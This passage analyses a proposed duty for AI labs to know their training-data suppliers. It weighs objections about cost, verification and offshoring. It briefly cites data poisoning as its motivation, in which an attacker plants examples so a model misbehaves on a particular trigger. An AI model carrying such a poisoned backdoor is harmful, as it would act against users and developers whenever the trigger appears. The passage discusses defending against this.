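Sherman's main concern is security. An attacker can poison a dataset by adding examples that make a model misbehave, sometimes only when it meets a particular trigger. Encryption and access controls protect data after a developer has collected it, but they do not help if the data was already poisoned. Knowing the supplier might help. The same file of names, sources and contracts would also help a lab detect stolen or hazardous data, so the cost of keeping the file could be spread over several risks. Sherman recommends the practice to organisations but does not set out a legal duty with penalties. The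 incentive example suggests that a voluntary practice would be weakest where a lab expects to dislike what it would find.

Sherman admits that many suppliers are opaque and that the chain of custody for public datasets is often unclear. But he argues that companies face similar problems with software and still reduce the risk through audits and monitoring. A legal duty faces three other objections.

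One fear is that labs would collect paperwork that changes nothing. American minerals reports support this fear, since most companies that investigate still can't say where their metals came from. The duty would have to include some verification, but even a few checks can be effective. If a reseller has invented all forty of its authors, one telephone call is likely to expose it. If it has invented only four of them, three calls to authors chosen at random have a 28 per cent chance of reaching a false name, and ten calls have a 70 per cent chance. The lab must also refuse data when the answers don't make sense.

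Small suppliers might also lose customers. If a check costs $20,000, it adds 40 per cent to the price of a $50,000 archive but only 0.4 per cent to that of a $5 million corpus. Legislators could reduce this burden by basing the depth of the check on the hazard. An archive of folk songs might need only a signed statement, while a small virology dataset would need a full investigation. Labs could also share the results, so that a supplier went through one check instead of nine, but one mistaken approval would then mislead every lab that relied on it, much as a false mineral tag misleads every later buyer. Even with both measures, some small suppliers would probably lose business.

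The hardest objection to answer is that the trade would move abroad. A reseller can register in another country within days and send its data anywhere. A duty on labs partly solves this, because they would have to investigate a foreign reseller as thoroughly as a domestic one. Labs could move too, but a country can apply the duty to any model offered to its residents, as California's disclosure law does. Moving to China would not help a lab that wanted to serve the public there, since the Chinese standard already calls for suppliers' records. A developer could still train in a country without such a rule and publish the weights for anyone to download. Neither a know-your-supplier duty nor any other domestic rule about who may sell data to whom would stop that.
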